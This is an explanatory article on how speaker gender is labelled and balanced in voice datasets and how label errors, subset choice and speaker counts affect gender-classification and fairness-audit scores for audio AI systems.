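# Speaker gender in voice datasets: labels, balance, and what gender classification reveals about bias in audio AI

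## How a voice signals gender, and what speaker-attribute tasks ask

Speaker gender recognition is the task of naming a person's gender from a recording of their voice. It is one of several speaker-attribute tasks, which concern the person talking (their gender, age or accent) rather than what they say. *AudioBench* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2024) includes a typical version for AI models that take sound as input. The model receives a clip from VoxCeleb, a collection of celebrity interviews, and is asked whether the speaker is male or female. The dataset stores a one-word label for the clip, such as "female", and a separate language model compares the answer with that label and marks it right or wrong.

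The test repeats this for about 4,800 clips, averaging eight seconds each. The best of the four audio models in the study, Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio-Instruct, scored 99 out of 100. Wang and colleagues also ran a pipeline in which one program transcribes the clip and a text-only model answers from the transcript. It scored 53, close to the 50 expected from guessing, so the information must lie almost entirely in the sound of the voice.

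### Pitch and resonance

*Rethinking the frequency code* summarises how phoneticians divide voice production into a source and a filter. The source is the vocal folds, two strips of tissue in the larynx that vibrate as air passes. Their rate of vibration, measured in hertz (cycles per second), is the fundamental frequency, which listeners hear as pitch. The filter is the vocal tract, the throat and mouth above the larynx, which strengthens some frequencies, called formants, and weakens others. Moving the tongue shifts the formants to produce different vowels, but their overall spacing depends on the length of the tract.

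Puberty changes both the vocal folds and the vocal tract. Cartei, Cowles and Reby (2012), in *Spontaneous Voice Gender Imitation Abilities in Adult Speakers*, give average vocal fold lengths of 16 mm for men and 10 mm for women. Longer folds vibrate more slowly, so men's vibrate at about 120 Hz and women's at about 200 Hz. Men's vocal tracts average 18 cm and women's 15 cm, partly because men are taller and partly because the male larynx drops further down the throat in adolescence.

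The effect of those three centimetres follows from treating the vocal tract as a uniform tube, closed at the vocal folds and open at the lips. Such a tube resonates when its length is one quarter, three quarters, five quarters and so on of a wavelength. For a tube of length *L* and a speed of sound *c*, which *Formant analysis of vertebrate vocalizations* puts at about 350 metres per second in warm, humid air, the *i*-th formant is at (2*i* − 1)*c*/4*L*, and neighbouring formants are *c*/2*L* apart. Formants should therefore be about 970 Hz apart in an 18 cm tract and 1,170 Hz apart in a 15 cm tract. Cartei and colleagues measured 1,022 Hz in male students and 1,182 Hz in female students, which is close considering that a real vocal tract is not a uniform tube.

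The overlap between men's and women's pitch depends on what one measures. The University of Sydney's *Acoustic Analysis Normative Data Reference Sheet* (2025) gives the mean and standard deviation of speakers' average pitch in conversation, from a study of Australian English. Faulkner's mailing-list post *Re: Voiced speech fundamental frequency* (2000) summarises the typical ranges from a 1987 clinical handbook. *Acoustic Measures of Brazilian Transgender Women's Voices* repeats the lowest and highest values from an earlier study of English speakers.

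| Source | Measure | Men (Hz) | Women (Hz) |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Sydney | Mean of speakers' averages (standard deviation) | 115 (21) | 199 (28) |
| Faulkner | Typical range | 85–155 | 165–255 |
| *Acoustic Measures of Brazilian Transgender Women's Voices* | Minimum to maximum | 60–260 | 128–520 |

The Sydney ranges for men and women overlap, whereas the handbook ranges leave a gap between 155 and 165 Hz. Two standard deviations either side of the Sydney mean cover roughly 73–157 Hz for men and 143–255 Hz for women, so the overlap runs from 143 to 157 Hz. Speech therapists work with a similar range, which *Speech therapy for transgender women* calls the "ambiguous pitch range" and puts at 145 to 165 Hz.

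The overlap in the last row, from 128 to 260 Hz, is much wider because it compares the extremes of men's and women's pitch. Everyone's pitch rises and falls within a sentence, which is why *Development of voice perception is dissociated across gender cues in school-age children* (Nagels, Gaudrain and colleagues, 2020) describes men's and women's ranges as largely overlapping. Most of the overlap disappears when each speaker's pitch is averaged first. The linguistics blog Language Log (2007) reported relatively little overlap in speakers' median pitch.

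If average pitch follows a normal distribution in both groups, the Sydney figures imply that a cut at 150 Hz would misclassify about 5% of men and 4% of women. This one-line rule would get around 95% of adults right, so a large neural network that scores 97% is only about two points better. More recent measurements suggest an even cleaner split. In *Acoustic and perceptual evidence relevant to sexual selection in human voice dimorphism*, He, Tang and Xian (2026) recorded 40 men and 40 women reading a Mandarin passage and found a difference of 97.5 Hz, about four standard deviations. But their speakers were all about twenty years old and read the same text in the same laboratory.

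Average pitch varies with the type of recording and the speaker's age. In *Assessment of Two Audio-Recording Methods for Remote Collection of Vocal Biomarkers*, women averaged 189 Hz and men 123 Hz when reading aloud. In phone interviews they averaged 171 and 133 Hz, narrowing the gap from 66 Hz to 38. The phone line, the switch from reading to conversation and the pitch-tracking software could each have played a part. HyperPhysics' *Same Vowel, Different Pitch*, a page on a physics teaching site, describes a study that recorded young women in 1945 and traced fifteen of them in 1993. The group's mean pitch had fallen from 229 to 181 Hz. In a separate study of men of different ages, pitch was higher late in life, at 146 Hz for men in their eighties compared with 107 Hz for men in their forties.

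### Children's voices and learned habits

Before puberty, boys and girls have similar voices. Nagels and colleagues report that their pitch overlaps heavily until about age 12 and that their vocal tracts do not differ in length. The Sydney sheet gives an average of 270 Hz for ten-year-olds, well above the average for women, so a 150 Hz cutoff would label practically every ten-year-old boy as female.

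Boys' and girls' voices still differ before puberty. Eight-year-old boys have formants about 9% lower than girls their age, and *Adults' Perception of Children's Vowel Production* found the same pattern in children under seven, with a difference in formants but no reliable difference in pitch. The cause is unsettled. One proposal is that boys' vocal tracts are wider than girls' but not longer. Cartei and colleagues think children learn gendered ways of speaking, such as rounding or spreading the lips, which slightly lengthens or shortens the vocal tract.

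Adults can make their voices sound more feminine or masculine on request. Cartei and colleagues had 32 British students read aloud in their normal voice, then as femininely and as masculinely as they could. On single words, the men's average pitch rose from 108 to 152 Hz in the feminine version, and the women's fell from 202 to 186 Hz in the masculine one. This narrowed the gap between the groups from 95 to 33 Hz, without any training.

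Manner of speaking, as well as pitch, affects whether a voice sounds male or female. In *Gender-ambiguous voice generation through feminine speaking style transfer in male voices*, Koutsogiannaki, Mc Dowall and Agiomyrgiannakis (2024) raised the pitch of two synthetic male voices towards 170 Hz, which they treat as the male–female boundary. In one version they changed only the pitch, and in another they also carried over the intonation and pacing of a synthetic female voice. For one of the two voices, the 35 listeners' judgments of the pitch-only version did not differ significantly from their judgments of ordinary male voices, while the version with the female manner of speaking was rated as neither clearly male nor clearly female. The study used only two voices, and the conversion may have carried over more than style.

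*Voice gender diversity*, a review of 45 studies by Rosi and McGettigan (2025), found that pitch is the strongest predictor of the gender listeners assign to a voice, and that formants matter too. The rise and fall of pitch usually adds little, though it had a larger effect in one study of transgender speakers. Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Twists, Humps, and Pebbles* that conventions also differ between languages, so the gap between men's and women's pitch is not the same in Japanese as in English.

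### Sex, identity, perception and label

"Gender" in a benchmark can mean four things, which usually agree. Sex is a biological category, in practice usually the one on a person's birth record. Gender identity is the gender a person identifies as. Perceived gender is the one listeners assign to the voice. The gender label is the value stored in the dataset, which may come from any of the other three.

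Researchers do not always distinguish a speaker's gender from how the voice sounds. *AudioMarathon* (2025), a benchmark of long recordings, instructs the model to identify the speaker's gender but then asks, "Is this a male or female voice?" The two tasks can have different answers. He et al. are more careful, using "sex" for the category that participants reported at recruitment and stating that they did not assess gender identity.

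For *Speech After Gender*, Netzorg, Cote and colleagues (2024) made the Versatile Voice Dataset with three trans-feminine voice teachers (people recorded as male at birth whose identity is feminine). One of them, Speaker 001, who uses she/her pronouns, read the same six sentences in 27 voices, combining low, medium and high settings of pitch, resonance and "weight" (roughly, how heavy or buzzy the voice sounds). The researchers ran two gender classifiers on the teachers' clips. The classifiers had been right 99.1% and 97.0% of the time on a standard set of English recordings, but for each teacher their output covered almost the full range from certain female to certain male.

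Speaker 001's perceived gender very probably varied between clips, though her birth record and identity stayed the same. The study did not measure perceived gender, since its listeners judged only whether two clips came from the same person. A dataset would normally store a single label for her, so a classifier that responds to the sound of the voice would get some of her clips "wrong" whichever label the dataset used.

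*TMASC* (Wong, 2026) surveyed 196 transmasculine people, typically recorded as female at birth, who described their gender in their own words, including man, non-binary and genderqueer. Sixty-six also sent recordings. Their pitch averaged 119 Hz, in the middle of the usual male range, though individuals ranged from 78 to 185 Hz. Pitch was only weakly related to how masculine they thought their voices sounded. The pitch figures depend on the software used. Praat, another widely used program, gave an average of 151 Hz for the same recordings and a maximum of 489 Hz, which looks like a tracking error.

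### The systems and their measures

Gender recognition is related to several better-known speech technologies. One is speech recognition, which turns speech into text. Researchers score it by word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words in the transcript divided by the number of words spoken. One mistake in a ten-word sentence gives an error rate of 10%.

Speaker verification decides whether two recordings come from the same person, as when a bank checks a caller's voice. The system scores how similar the recordings are and accepts the pair if the score is above a threshold. A low threshold makes it accept more impostors, and a high one makes it reject more real customers, so researchers report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where both mistakes are equally frequent. Netzorg and colleagues tested two verification systems, which had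 equal error rates below 1% on VoxCeleb but 21.5% and 29.0% on the three voice teachers.

Synthetic speech detection is also an accept-or-reject decision, meant to tell human recordings from machine-made ones. Audio language models, the newest of these systems, take sound as input and respond in text or speech, so one model can transcribe a clip, describe its speaker and answer questions about it.

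Most of these systems turn a recording into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. Researchers test what an embedding contains by training a probe, a small classifier that sees only those numbers. *MAEB* (El Assadi, Chung and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of more than fifty audio models, uses logistic regression with just eight examples per class. If a classifier this simple can identify a speaker's gender, the embedding already contains that information in an accessible form, though the larger system may not use it. Researchers usually score probes and gender classifiers by accuracy, the share of clips they get right, which can make a model look better than it is when most clips come from one gender.

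### Scoring gender, and sorting by it

Many audio benchmarks test gender classification. *Benchmarking LLMs on the Massive Sound Embedding Benchmark (MSEB)* (2026) tests it on two datasets, and *MERaLiON-GR* (2026) describes a model built only for this task and reports results on 15 test sets. The task is popular largely for practical reasons. Datasets already include gender labels, usually with two values, so a benchmark builder only has to write a question and count the answers. The cue is also strong, as the 150 Hz rule shows, whereas age is a matter of degree and accents have no agreed list. In *AudioBench*, the gender and accent tests both use VoxCeleb, with the same number and length of clips. On these tests, Qwen2-Audio-Instruct scored 99 on gender and 29 on accent.

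In all these tests gender is a capability, and a higher score is better. The same labels have another use, as a way of sorting speakers to check a system whose job has nothing to do with gender. Attanasio and colleagues audited two speech recognisers, OpenAI's Whisper and Meta's SeamlessM4T, in 19 languages. They split the recordings by label, computed the error rate for each group, and expressed the difference as a percentage of the men's rate:

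gap = 100 × (women's error rate − men's error rate) / men's error rate

With error rates of 12% for women and 10% for men, the gap is 20% relative to the men's rate. Both recognisers showed gaps, but whether women or men had more errors depended on the language and dataset.

Audits of this kind are needed because a speech system receives information about the speaker whether or not anyone wants it to. An editor can delete a gendered word from a text, but Lin, Tsai and colleagues explain in *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026) that in speech the words and the speaker's traits share the same signal, and crude attempts to remove the traits tend to damage the rest. A single test can also combine the two uses. In *Speaker Verification with Speech-Aware LLMs* (2026), the prompt asked audio language models whether two clips came from the same person and told them to consider accent, gender and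 prosody. Most of the models also described the speakers' gender, so the researchers could score those descriptions as well as the verdicts.

Wrong gender labels affect capability tests and audits differently. In a capability test, a wrong label can mark a right answer as an error or a wrong answer as correct, which limits the score even a perfect model could reach. In an audit, the system isn't asked to predict gender, so a wrong label only puts a speaker in the wrong group. Random mistakes mix the groups and make a real gap between them look smaller. Mistakes that fall mostly on particular speakers, such as women with low voices, can make the gap look larger or smaller.

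## Where speaker gender labels come from

The source of a gender label affects how often it is wrong and for which speakers. The speaker may have supplied the label, or the dataset builder may have looked the speaker up, listened to the recording or run a classifier on it. Synthetic voices are a separate case because there is no speaker to ask.

### Self-report

Contributors to Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of recordings of volunteers reading sentences aloud, can state their gender or skip the question. Mozilla Common Voice's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 25.0* (2026), the datasheet for the March 2026 English release, lists 99,724 speakers, of whom 21,830 (22%) had declared a gender. Those speakers recorded 61% of the clips. The rows of the datasheet's gender table add up to about 2,300 more speakers than the total, so some people appear twice, probably because they filled in the field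 partway through their recordings.

The meaning of a declared label in Common Voice changed in February 2024. Until then, the field was called "gender" and offered male, female and other. Mozilla renamed it "Sex or Gender" and offered six options: female/feminine, male/masculine, intersex, transgender, non-binary and "don't wish to say". Mozilla Foundation's *Expanding gender options on Common Voice* explains that many datasets use the word gender for what is really sex, and that Mozilla wanted contributors to choose what to report about either. As a result, nobody using the data can tell whether a given "female/feminine" label records sex or gender identity. For most speakers the two agree, but a transgender woman could accurately choose either "female/feminine" or "transgender" and can pick only one. Sheppard, Ovalle and colleagues (2026) add in *Queer inclusion in speech datasets* that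 a separate "transgender" option could imply that transgender women are not women.

The change also erased some answers, because Mozilla reset every "other" to "no information" to avoid assuming why people had chosen it. In the German release of March 2023, "other" is listed at 1% of 925,350 clips, or roughly 9,000, in a statistics file posted by sanchit-gandhi as *release_stats.py*. Unless those speakers later picked a new option, their clips now look the same as those of people who never answered. The English collection, nearly three times as large as the German one, had 557 clips with a transgender or non-binary label in 2026.

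Sheppard and colleagues audited six English speech datasets that researchers use, or might use, to check speech systems for unequal performance. All six relied on self-reported gender, but they collected it in different ways. Meta's Casual Conversations v2 offered cis man, cis woman, transgender man, transgender woman and non-binary. EdAcc, a University of Edinburgh corpus of accents, let speakers describe their gender in their own words. Three of the others contain only the labels male and female.

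Only self-report can record gender identity directly. Sanchez, Ross and Markl (2024) argue in *Beyond the binary* that nobody can accurately determine a person's gender from their face, body or voice, so the only way to know is to ask. The problems with self-reported labels are mostly that speakers leave the question blank or have too few options to choose from. The labels are only occasionally wrong, as could happen if two people record under one profile.

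### Public biographies

VoxCeleb's builders used YouTube interviews with celebrities, so they didn't need to ask speakers their gender. According to *Learnable PINs* (2018), gender and nationality labels can be obtained from a speaker's identity alone, but age labels cannot, because age changes from video to video. These gender labels record the gender given in reference works, which is normally the person's public gender identity.

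Hechmi, Trong and colleagues (2021), in *VoxCeleb Enrichment for Age and Gender Recognition*, checked VoxCeleb's gender labels. They looked up all 7,365 speakers in Google's Knowledge Graph, DBpedia and Wikidata, and accepted a gender only where all three agreed, which happened for 5,536 people. VoxCeleb's label matched for 5,494 of them. Of the 42 mismatches, 32 were women labelled male in VoxCeleb and nine were men labelled female. The last was a transgender woman labelled female in VoxCeleb and transgender in the databases, which is a difference in categories rather than an error.

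Lookups can identify the wrong person. Hechmi and colleagues mention two men named Paolo Ruffini, a mathematician born in 1765 and a present-day actor. They also found that video descriptions can contain jokes, such as naming the American host Conan O'Brien as Tarja Halonen, the former president of Finland, because the two look alike.

The 42 mismatches amount to 0.8% of the speakers checked. The rate for the whole dataset is probably higher, because the other 1,829 speakers have missing or conflicting records, where mistakes are most likely. The three databases also draw partly on Wikipedia, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent sources. A biography can also give a gender that doesn't match the recording if the speaker transitioned after the interview.

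Some researchers use pronouns as the label. *Different Speech Translation Models Encode and Translate Speaker Gender Differently* (2025) sorts speakers from *MuST-C*, a collection of translated TED talks, into "He" and "She" classes. That is a sensible choice for translation, where the program has to pick a grammatical gender for the speaker. A pronoun label shows how to refer to someone, which usually but not always matches how the voice sounds.

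### Listeners

A person who labels a clip by ear records perceived gender. Garnerin, Rossato and Besacier did this in their survey of open speech collections, *Gender Representation in Open Source Speech Resources* (2020). Seven small collections gave no gender information, so the researchers inferred it from papers, patterns in the speaker codes and listening. They concede that they relied on their own "perceptual stereotypes", mostly in languages they did not know. Since the pitch gap between men and women varies by language, a French listener may slightly misjudge where the male pitch range ends in another language.

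Listeners make most of their mistakes on voices near the boundary between typical male and female voices, such as those of low-voiced women. Software is also less accurate on these voices because it uses the same cues. A classifier therefore tends to score higher against listeners' labels than against self-report, but the higher score doesn't mean it identifies speakers' gender more accurately. Listeners' labels are still the right ones to use for a question about the voice itself, like the one in *AudioMarathon*.

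Finding out whether labels came from listeners can be difficult. MTEB's *AudioClassification*, a catalogue of tests for embedding models, tags each dataset with the origin of its labels. VoxPopuli, a set of European Parliament recordings with male and female labels, is tagged "human-annotated". Its speakers are politicians with public biographies, so annotators could have looked up their gender or judged it by listening. The same tag covers VoxPopuli's accent and language labels, which suggests that it describes the dataset in general. The second version of GLOBE, an English corpus built from Common Voice recordings (Wang, Song and Jha, *GLOBE*, 2024), is also tagged "human-annotated", but its gender labels would have come from the speakers themselves.

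### Software and synthetic voices

MTEB tags the gender and age labels in the third version of GLOBE as "automatic" but does not name the program that produced them. An automatic gender label records a program's estimate, which depends on how the voice sounds and on the labels in the program's training data. Automatic labels are attractive because they cost little. In *Add Audio Gender Classifier on the Web App with lightweight CNN*, a volunteer proposed filling Common Voice's many blank gender labels with guesses from a small neural network running in the contributor's browser. The contributor could overrule the guess. Under that plan, a label could mean that the speaker had stated a gender, accepted the program's guess, or not noticed it. Anyone using the data would need a second field to tell these apart.

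A synthetic voice has no sex or gender identity. The closest equivalent is the gender its designer intended, but the voice may not come out that way, as with the male voice that Koutsogiannaki and colleagues gave a female manner of speaking. Some generators have no intended gender unless the user asks for a particular voice. For *Who Gets the Mic?* (2025), researchers tested whether Bark, a speech generator, favoured male or female voices. They gave it sentences about professions and sentences with gender-coloured words, ten times each. They labelled the output with a classifier and then listened to it, because Bark sometimes produced poor or incomplete audio. Their labels therefore record perceived gender.

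Processing can have a similar effect on human recordings. In *MushanW_GLOBE_V2 · New Discussion*, lucasjin reported that two clips with the same speaker code sounded like one voice in the first version of GLOBE but like a man and a woman in the second, after audio enhancement. A label that correctly gives the speaker's gender would then not match the voice in one of the clips. This is one user's report from a few dozen samples, which is too little to estimate how often the problem occurs.

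### How many corpora record gender

Garnerin and colleagues drew their sample from OpenSLR, a website where researchers share speech resources for free. In November 2019 it held 66 distinct speech corpora in 33 languages. The team searched each corpus for gender information, first in its metadata, then in how its files were organised, and finally in any paper describing it. They found none for 24 corpora (36.4%), and almost 20% gave no information about speakers at all.

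Where gender information existed, it was usually a count of speakers. Only five corpora gave the amount of speech from each gender. With their own seven additions, Garnerin and colleagues could count 6,072 speakers, of whom 3,050 were women. Although the overall count was nearly balanced, the share of women varied by type of corpus. The researchers call speech "elicited" if someone recorded it for the corpus, and "non-elicited" if it would have existed anyway, like a broadcast or an audiobook.

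| Type of corpus | Corpora | Women | Men | Women's share of speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elicited | 41 | 1,782 | 1,596 | 52.8% |
| Non-elicited | 5 | 1,268 | 1,426 | 47.1% |
| Non-elicited, without LibriSpeech | 4 | 67 | 143 | 31.9% |
| For speech recognition | 12 | 2,523 | 2,615 | 49.1% |
| For synthetic speech | 10 | 124 | 70 | 63.9% |
| Purpose not stated | 25 | 403 | 337 | 54.5% |

LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings, accounts for about two fifths of all the speakers, and its makers deliberately balanced it by gender. Without it, men outnumber women two to one in non-elicited speech, though that figure is based on only 210 people.

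The survey counted utterances instead of speech time in the 32 corpora that reported them by gender. Women produced 33.5% of these utterances, but the counts were about even without three corpora that had very large numbers of male utterances. Garnerin and colleagues also found that the meaning of "utterance" varied between corpora, so neither figure is a good guide to how much women speak in these datasets.

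More recent counts suggest that elicited speech is balanced only when somebody recruits for balance. Common Voice is elicited but open to anyone. Among speakers labeled male or female in its 2026 English release, 23% are women, who recorded 29% of the clips. The 2023 German release had about seven clips from men for every one from a woman. Found speech still has more male speakers. *VoxCeleb2* (2018) describes a dataset with 61% male speakers as "fairly gender balanced", and the training data for the speech translation probes had 883 speakers in the "He" class and 534 in the "She" class.

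The audit by Sheppard and colleagues gives the newest comparison of how many speakers fall outside the two main gender categories. They made up 1.44% of about 5,567 speakers in Casual Conversations v2 and one of 122 in EdAcc. The audit found none in the other four datasets, including Common Voice 22.0 with 94,911 speakers. Three releases later, Mozilla's datasheet for Common Voice lists 17 non-binary and 11 transgender speakers. They may have joined or updated their profiles in between, or the audit may have missed them. Either way, they are about 0.03% of contributors, far too few to estimate an error rate reliably.

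### What dropping clips removes

People who build gender benchmarks usually want two classes, and the quickest way to get them is to discard every clip with another label or none. *Joint gender and age estimation based on speech signals using x-vectors* (2020), a typical case, kept only the Common Voice clips that had both an age and a gender label, and then only those labelled male or female, to match a second dataset. The same gender filter would keep 61% of the clips in Common Voice's 2026 English release but at most 24% of the speakers.

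People who leave the gender field blank may differ from those who fill it in. One example is the Common Voice collection for Pashto, a language of Afghanistan and Pakistan, which grew from under two hours in 2023 to 2,769 hours in 2025. In *From Scarcity to Scale*, Jahani, Dawodi and Baktash (2026) found that 57.76% of its clips had a female label, 0.26% had a male label and 41.97% had none. They listened to 300 of the unlabelled clips, chosen at random and without other information, and many sounded male.

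Dropping the clips with no gender label would leave 1,390,861 labelled female and 6,244 labelled male. A program that always answered "female" would be 99.6% accurate on them. If half of the unlabelled clips came from men, men's share of the whole collection would be about 21%, and dropping those clips would cut it to 0.4%. The half is only an illustration, because Jahani and colleagues do not give a percentage for the 300 clips. A few people could account for much of the skew, since a small group of contributors recorded most of the validated clips. If one of them left the gender field blank, dropping unlabelled clips would remove all of that person's recordings.

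Dropping "other" and non-binary labels hardly changes the overall score because these speakers are so few, but nobody can then measure how the system treats them. Attanasio and colleagues could compare a third group in their audit because they used Common Voice 16.0, which still had the "other" option, though that group had only 8 to 86 speakers depending on the language. Meta's Fair-Speech, a dataset made for checking fairness, had non-binary participants, but its makers left them out "to not show skewed results" because there were too few utterances.

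An error rate estimated from a small group is noisy, which is a fair reason not to print a single figure for that group. It is a weaker reason to delete the recordings, since another team could pool them with recordings from elsewhere. A stronger reason for caution is that a public set of labelled transgender and non-binary voices could help someone build a tool to identify such speakers. A later section covers whether datasets should hold these labels at all.

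### What a wrong label does to a score

Suppose a test has 1,000 clips and 2% of their gender labels are wrong. A perfect classifier would disagree with 20 labels and score 98%.

If all 20 labelling mistakes are men labelled female, the overall score is still 98%, but the classifier scores 96% on the "female" clips (480 of 500) and 100% on the 500 "male" clips. It appears to be 4 percentage points less accurate for women, although it made no mistakes and every clip marked wrong has a man's voice.

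For an imperfect classifier, let *a* be its true accuracy and *e* the share of wrong labels. If its mistakes have nothing to do with the labels' mistakes, its measured accuracy *m* is

*m* = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*

If a classifier has true accuracy *a* and a fraction *e* of the labels are wrong, its measured accuracy is *m* = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*, assuming two gender labels and independent errors. The second term counts the clips where the classifier and the label are both wrong, which are scored as correct. With *a* at 97% and *e* at 2%, the measured accuracy is 95.1%. Anyone who knows *e* can recover the true accuracy with *a* = (*m* − *e*)/(1 − 2*e*).

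On VoxCeleb, a perfect classifier would score about 99.3% against the original labels, with 99.1% on clips labelled male and 99.6% on clips labelled female. The half-point difference comes from the 32 women labelled male. This estimate uses the speakers checked by Hechmi and colleagues, gives each speaker one clip, and counts the transgender woman's original label as correct. Qwen2-Audio-Instruct scored 99 on VoxCeleb in *AudioBench*, which is close to that limit, so some of its remaining errors could be errors in the labels. The calculation cannot show how many, and the two samples are different.

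The same mistakes matter much less in an audit. In the earlier example, a speech recogniser has error rates of 12% for women and 10% for men. If 2% of the labels in each of two equal groups are swapped at random, the measured rates become 11.96% and 10.04%, and the gap shrinks from 2 points to 1.92. A label set too rough to rank two gender classifiers at 98% and 99% may still be good enough to find a gap in speech recognition, unless the mislabelled speakers are ones the recogniser transcribes unusually badly.

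### When a classifier supplies the answers

The formula assumes that the classifier's mistakes are unrelated to mistakes in the labels. This is least safe when another classifier produced the labels, as was the case for the third version of GLOBE, according to its tag.

Suppose program A is right on 97% of clips and supplies the gender labels used to test program B, which is also right on 97%. If their mistakes are unrelated, B scores 94.2%. If they make exactly the same mistakes, B scores 100%, while a perfect classifier would score 97%. The test measures agreement with A, so it can rank a less accurate program above a more accurate one when both are highly accurate.

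The classifier that labels a test set and the classifier being tested are likely to share mistakes, because gender classifiers rely on the same cues and often learn from the same few datasets. Shared mistakes can completely hide a gap in accuracy between women and men. For example, if classifier A labels the test set and mistakes 5% of women for men, those women are labeled male in the test. If classifier B makes the same mistakes and no others, it scores 100% on both labels while misclassifying 5% of women.

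Training a probe on such labels does not help, because the probe learns to reproduce A's decisions, so the embeddings that score best are the ones that make those decisions easiest to reproduce.

The problem is smaller when the labels come from a different kind of evidence. *Learnable PINs* estimated VoxCeleb speakers' ages by running a classifier on their faces in the video. The classifier makes mistakes, but they are less likely to coincide with those of a program that uses only the voice. Listening to a sample, as in *Who Gets the Mic?*, catches gross failures, though the same voices can mislead both the listener and the software. A better check is possible for GLOBE because some speakers in its source, Common Voice, stated their gender. Comparing the automatic labels with those answers would give an error rate for each gender, but only for the minority of contributors who answered.

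## How the choice of test speakers changes a benchmark score

Even with perfect labels, one classifier can get quite different scores on two samples from the same dataset. Most gender benchmarks use a sample because running dozens of models on every recording takes a lot of compute, so someone has to choose which clips to include.

### Stratified and class-balanced subsets

A stratified subset keeps the gender proportions of the full dataset. If men recorded 70% of the clips in the dataset, 70% of the clips in the subset are also by men. A class-balanced subset has equal numbers of clips from each gender label, whatever the proportions in the full dataset.

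Suppose a stratified subset has 700 clips from men and 300 from women, which is close to the mix in the English release of Common Voice. A classifier gets 98% of the men's clips right (686) and 88% of the women's (264). Its accuracy is 950 out of 1,000, or 95%, but its balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for the two groups, is 93%. A program that always answers "male" would score 70% on accuracy and 50% on balanced accuracy. A classifier with 75% accuracy would therefore beat that program by only 5 percentage points on this subset, but by 25 points on a class-balanced one.

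In general, if *p* is the share of clips from men, and *a*ₘ and *a*ᵥᵥ are the accuracies for men and women,

accuracy = *p* × *a*ₘ + (1 − *p*) × *a*ᵥᵥ

and balanced accuracy is the same sum with *p* fixed at one half. The choice can reverse a ranking. A second classifier that gets 93% of men and 95% of women right scores 93.6% on the 70/30 subset, behind the first one's 95%. On a class-balanced subset it scores 94% and wins, because the first one drops to 93%.

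Accuracy on a stratified subset, which keeps the dataset's gender proportions, estimates how well a classifier would label the rest of that dataset. It is a poor guide to accuracy on other data, because those proportions usually reflect who happened to volunteer or appear on television. If benchmark builders report accuracy for each gender, readers can calculate both this figure and the accuracy on a gender-balanced subset.

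A stratified subset contains too few clips from a rare group to measure accuracy for that group reliably. In the Pashto collection of Common Voice, 0.4% of the clips with a gender label are labelled male. A stratified sample of 2,000 of those clips would contain about nine male ones, so one mistake would change the accuracy for men by 11 percentage points.

### Clips and speakers

A test set can have the same number of clips for men and women but different numbers of speakers. If 500 clips come from fifty men and 500 come from five women, the test is class-balanced, but its accuracy for women is measured on only five voices.

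In real datasets, women's share of the recordings can be higher or lower than their share of the speakers. In Common Voice's English release, the average woman recorded about 1.4 times as many clips as the average man. In VoxCeleb1, the earlier of VoxCeleb's two parts, women have fewer utterances each than men. *Bias in Automated Speaker Recognition* (Hutiri and Ding, 2022) compares speakers with utterances in the dataset's three standard tests. In the smallest test, women are 38% of the 40 speakers but supply 29.5% of the utterances, so the average woman has about two thirds as many as the average man. In the other two tests, she has nearly 90% as many.

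Measures of dataset balance can overlook the number of speakers. *EuqAud* (Jayawardena, Haddela and colleagues, 2026) proposes a formula that rates a speech dataset from −10 (dominated by women) to 10 (dominated by men). It uses the number of clips and the amount of speech from each gender, plus the spread of pitch, energy and amplitude, but not the number of speakers. A few women who talk a lot and have varied voices could therefore score like a much larger group. To fit the formula, Jayawardena and colleagues reduced one gender's speech time and acoustic spread in steps of 5% and trained it to predict the size of the reduction. They held the clip counts fixed, so the scores reflect reduced speech time and acoustic spread better than they reflect missing speakers.

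The number of speakers matters because two clips of one person carry less information than clips of two people. If a classifier mistakes a low-voiced woman for a man in one clip, it will probably do so in her next clip too. Statisticians measure this with the within-speaker correlation, ρ. At 0, a mistake on one clip gives no hint about the speaker's other clips. At 1, the classifier gets either all of a speaker's clips right or none of them. For *n* clips with *m* from each speaker, the effective sample size, meaning the number of independent clips that would carry the same information, is

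*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

If a test set has 25 clips from each of 40 speakers, and results on clips from the same speaker have a correlation of 0.5, its 1,000 clips are equivalent to 1,000 / (1 + 24 × 0.5), or about 77, independent clips. The usual 95% margin of error for a score *s* on *n* independent clips is 1.96 × √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*). At a score of 95%, the margin is 1.4 points for 1,000 independent clips and 4.9 points for 77.

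| Speakers | Clips from each | Total clips | Effective sample size | 95% margin around a score of 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.4 points |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 333 | 2.3 points |
| 40 | 25 | 1,000 | 77 | 4.9 points |
| 40 | 1,000 | 40,000 | 80 | 4.8 points |

Going from 1,000 clips to 40,000 with the same 40 people barely increases the effective sample size. It cannot exceed the number of speakers divided by ρ, however many clips each person records, so the limit here is 80.

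The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, and the real value will vary with the classifier and the recordings. At 0.1, the 40-speaker test would have an effective size of 294 and a margin of 2.5 points, still nearly double the margin calculated from the clip count. A benchmark builder who knows which speaker each clip comes from can avoid assuming a value by bootstrapping by speaker, the standard method. This involves drawing 40 speakers at random from the test's 40, allowing repeats, recomputing the score from all their clips, and doing this a few thousand times. The spread of the resulting scores gives the margin.

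The problem is worse for a gap between genders, because each gender makes up only part of the sample. Suppose the 70/30 subset above came from 28 men and 12 women with 25 clips each. If clips from the same speaker had a correlation of 0.5, the 95% margin on the ten-point gap between 98% and 88% would be about 14 points, so the gap could be chance. If the same number of clips came from 1,000 different people, the margin would be under 4 points and the gap would be very unlikely to be chance. With only 40 speakers, mislabelling one person would also lower a perfect classifier's score by 2.5 points.

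A small sample of test speakers is less of a problem when comparing two classifiers than when measuring the accuracy of one. Both classifiers are tested on the same voices, so an unusually hard speaker tends to lower both scores.

### Speakers who appear in both training and test data

A classifier can do well on a test clip because it was trained on other clips of the same person. It may have learned to link that voice to its label, which doesn't help it classify new speakers. Researchers call this speaker leakage. If a classifier is right on 99% of clips from speakers in its training data and 91% of clips from new speakers, a test with half of each gives a score of 95%. That is four points higher than its accuracy on new speakers, which is what most users care about.

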